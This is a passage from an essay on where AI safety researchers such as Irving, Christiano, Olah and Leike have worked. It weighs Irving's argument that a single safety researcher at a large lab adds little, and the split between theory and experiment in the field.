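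Anthropic also rebuilt much of what OpenAI had offered. It trains large language models, employs engineers who know how to run them, and sells access to pay for both. Olah and Leike have done well there, which shows that they could do their research outside OpenAI, but not that they could have done it without a company of that kind. The careers of Christiano and Irving are more informative on this point because both eventually went to places that didn't train leading models. Christiano turned to theory, and Irving largely did too after he left DeepMind. They wanted to do theory, but it was also the research that such places could support best.

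The growth of the field makes OpenAI look more self-sufficient than it would have been in 2019. When Irving left, few people anywhere had trained a language model on human feedback. By 2024 OpenAI could hire from a much larger pool, and many candidates had learned the subject from papers by the people they were replacing. Growth has helped independent groups too. Irving pointed out that several recent studies of how models acquire a good or bad character used small models that anyone can download. In 2018 his team had to work next to the people building GPT-2.

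### Would a laboratory fill the gap?

Irving now thinks that many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments or non-profits. He told 80,000 Hours that people tend to see themselves as the only person pursuing a particular agenda and therefore feel they must stay. He would rather they thought of themselves as safety researchers with broad knowledge. He argued that a laboratory would probably "pick up the slack" to some degree if one of them left, and that because so many already work at the laboratories, an additional researcher contributes less there than elsewhere. He was talking about individual moves, and said it would probably be bad if everyone left at once.

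That comes close to claiming that one safety researcher at a large laboratory now makes little counterfactual difference. Irving has an interest in the conclusion, since he was recruiting for Resolution in the same interview, but his own career partly supports it. OpenAI's work on RLHF continued without him. He was harder to replace on debate, even while Christiano and Barnes were still there, and after they left too, nobody at OpenAI took the theory much further.

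Irving said that theory is also the exception at laboratories today, which do hardly any of it, although they have begun to say they want to. He thinks this is because experiments have worked extremely well in machine learning for decades, so people at the laboratories have every reason to trust them. But he doubts that experiments on current models will reveal what happens when models become more capable than the people supervising them.

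Irving and Amodei were already arguing at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019 about whether a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew, and they sketched their positions on a blackboard. Amodei expected that it would. Irving was less confident, and he suspects that people who share his doubts have gradually left the laboratories while those with more faith in the models have stayed. If so, a laboratory will find it easy to replace a departing experimenter but much harder to replace a theorist, because the people most likely to want the theorist's job have already left.
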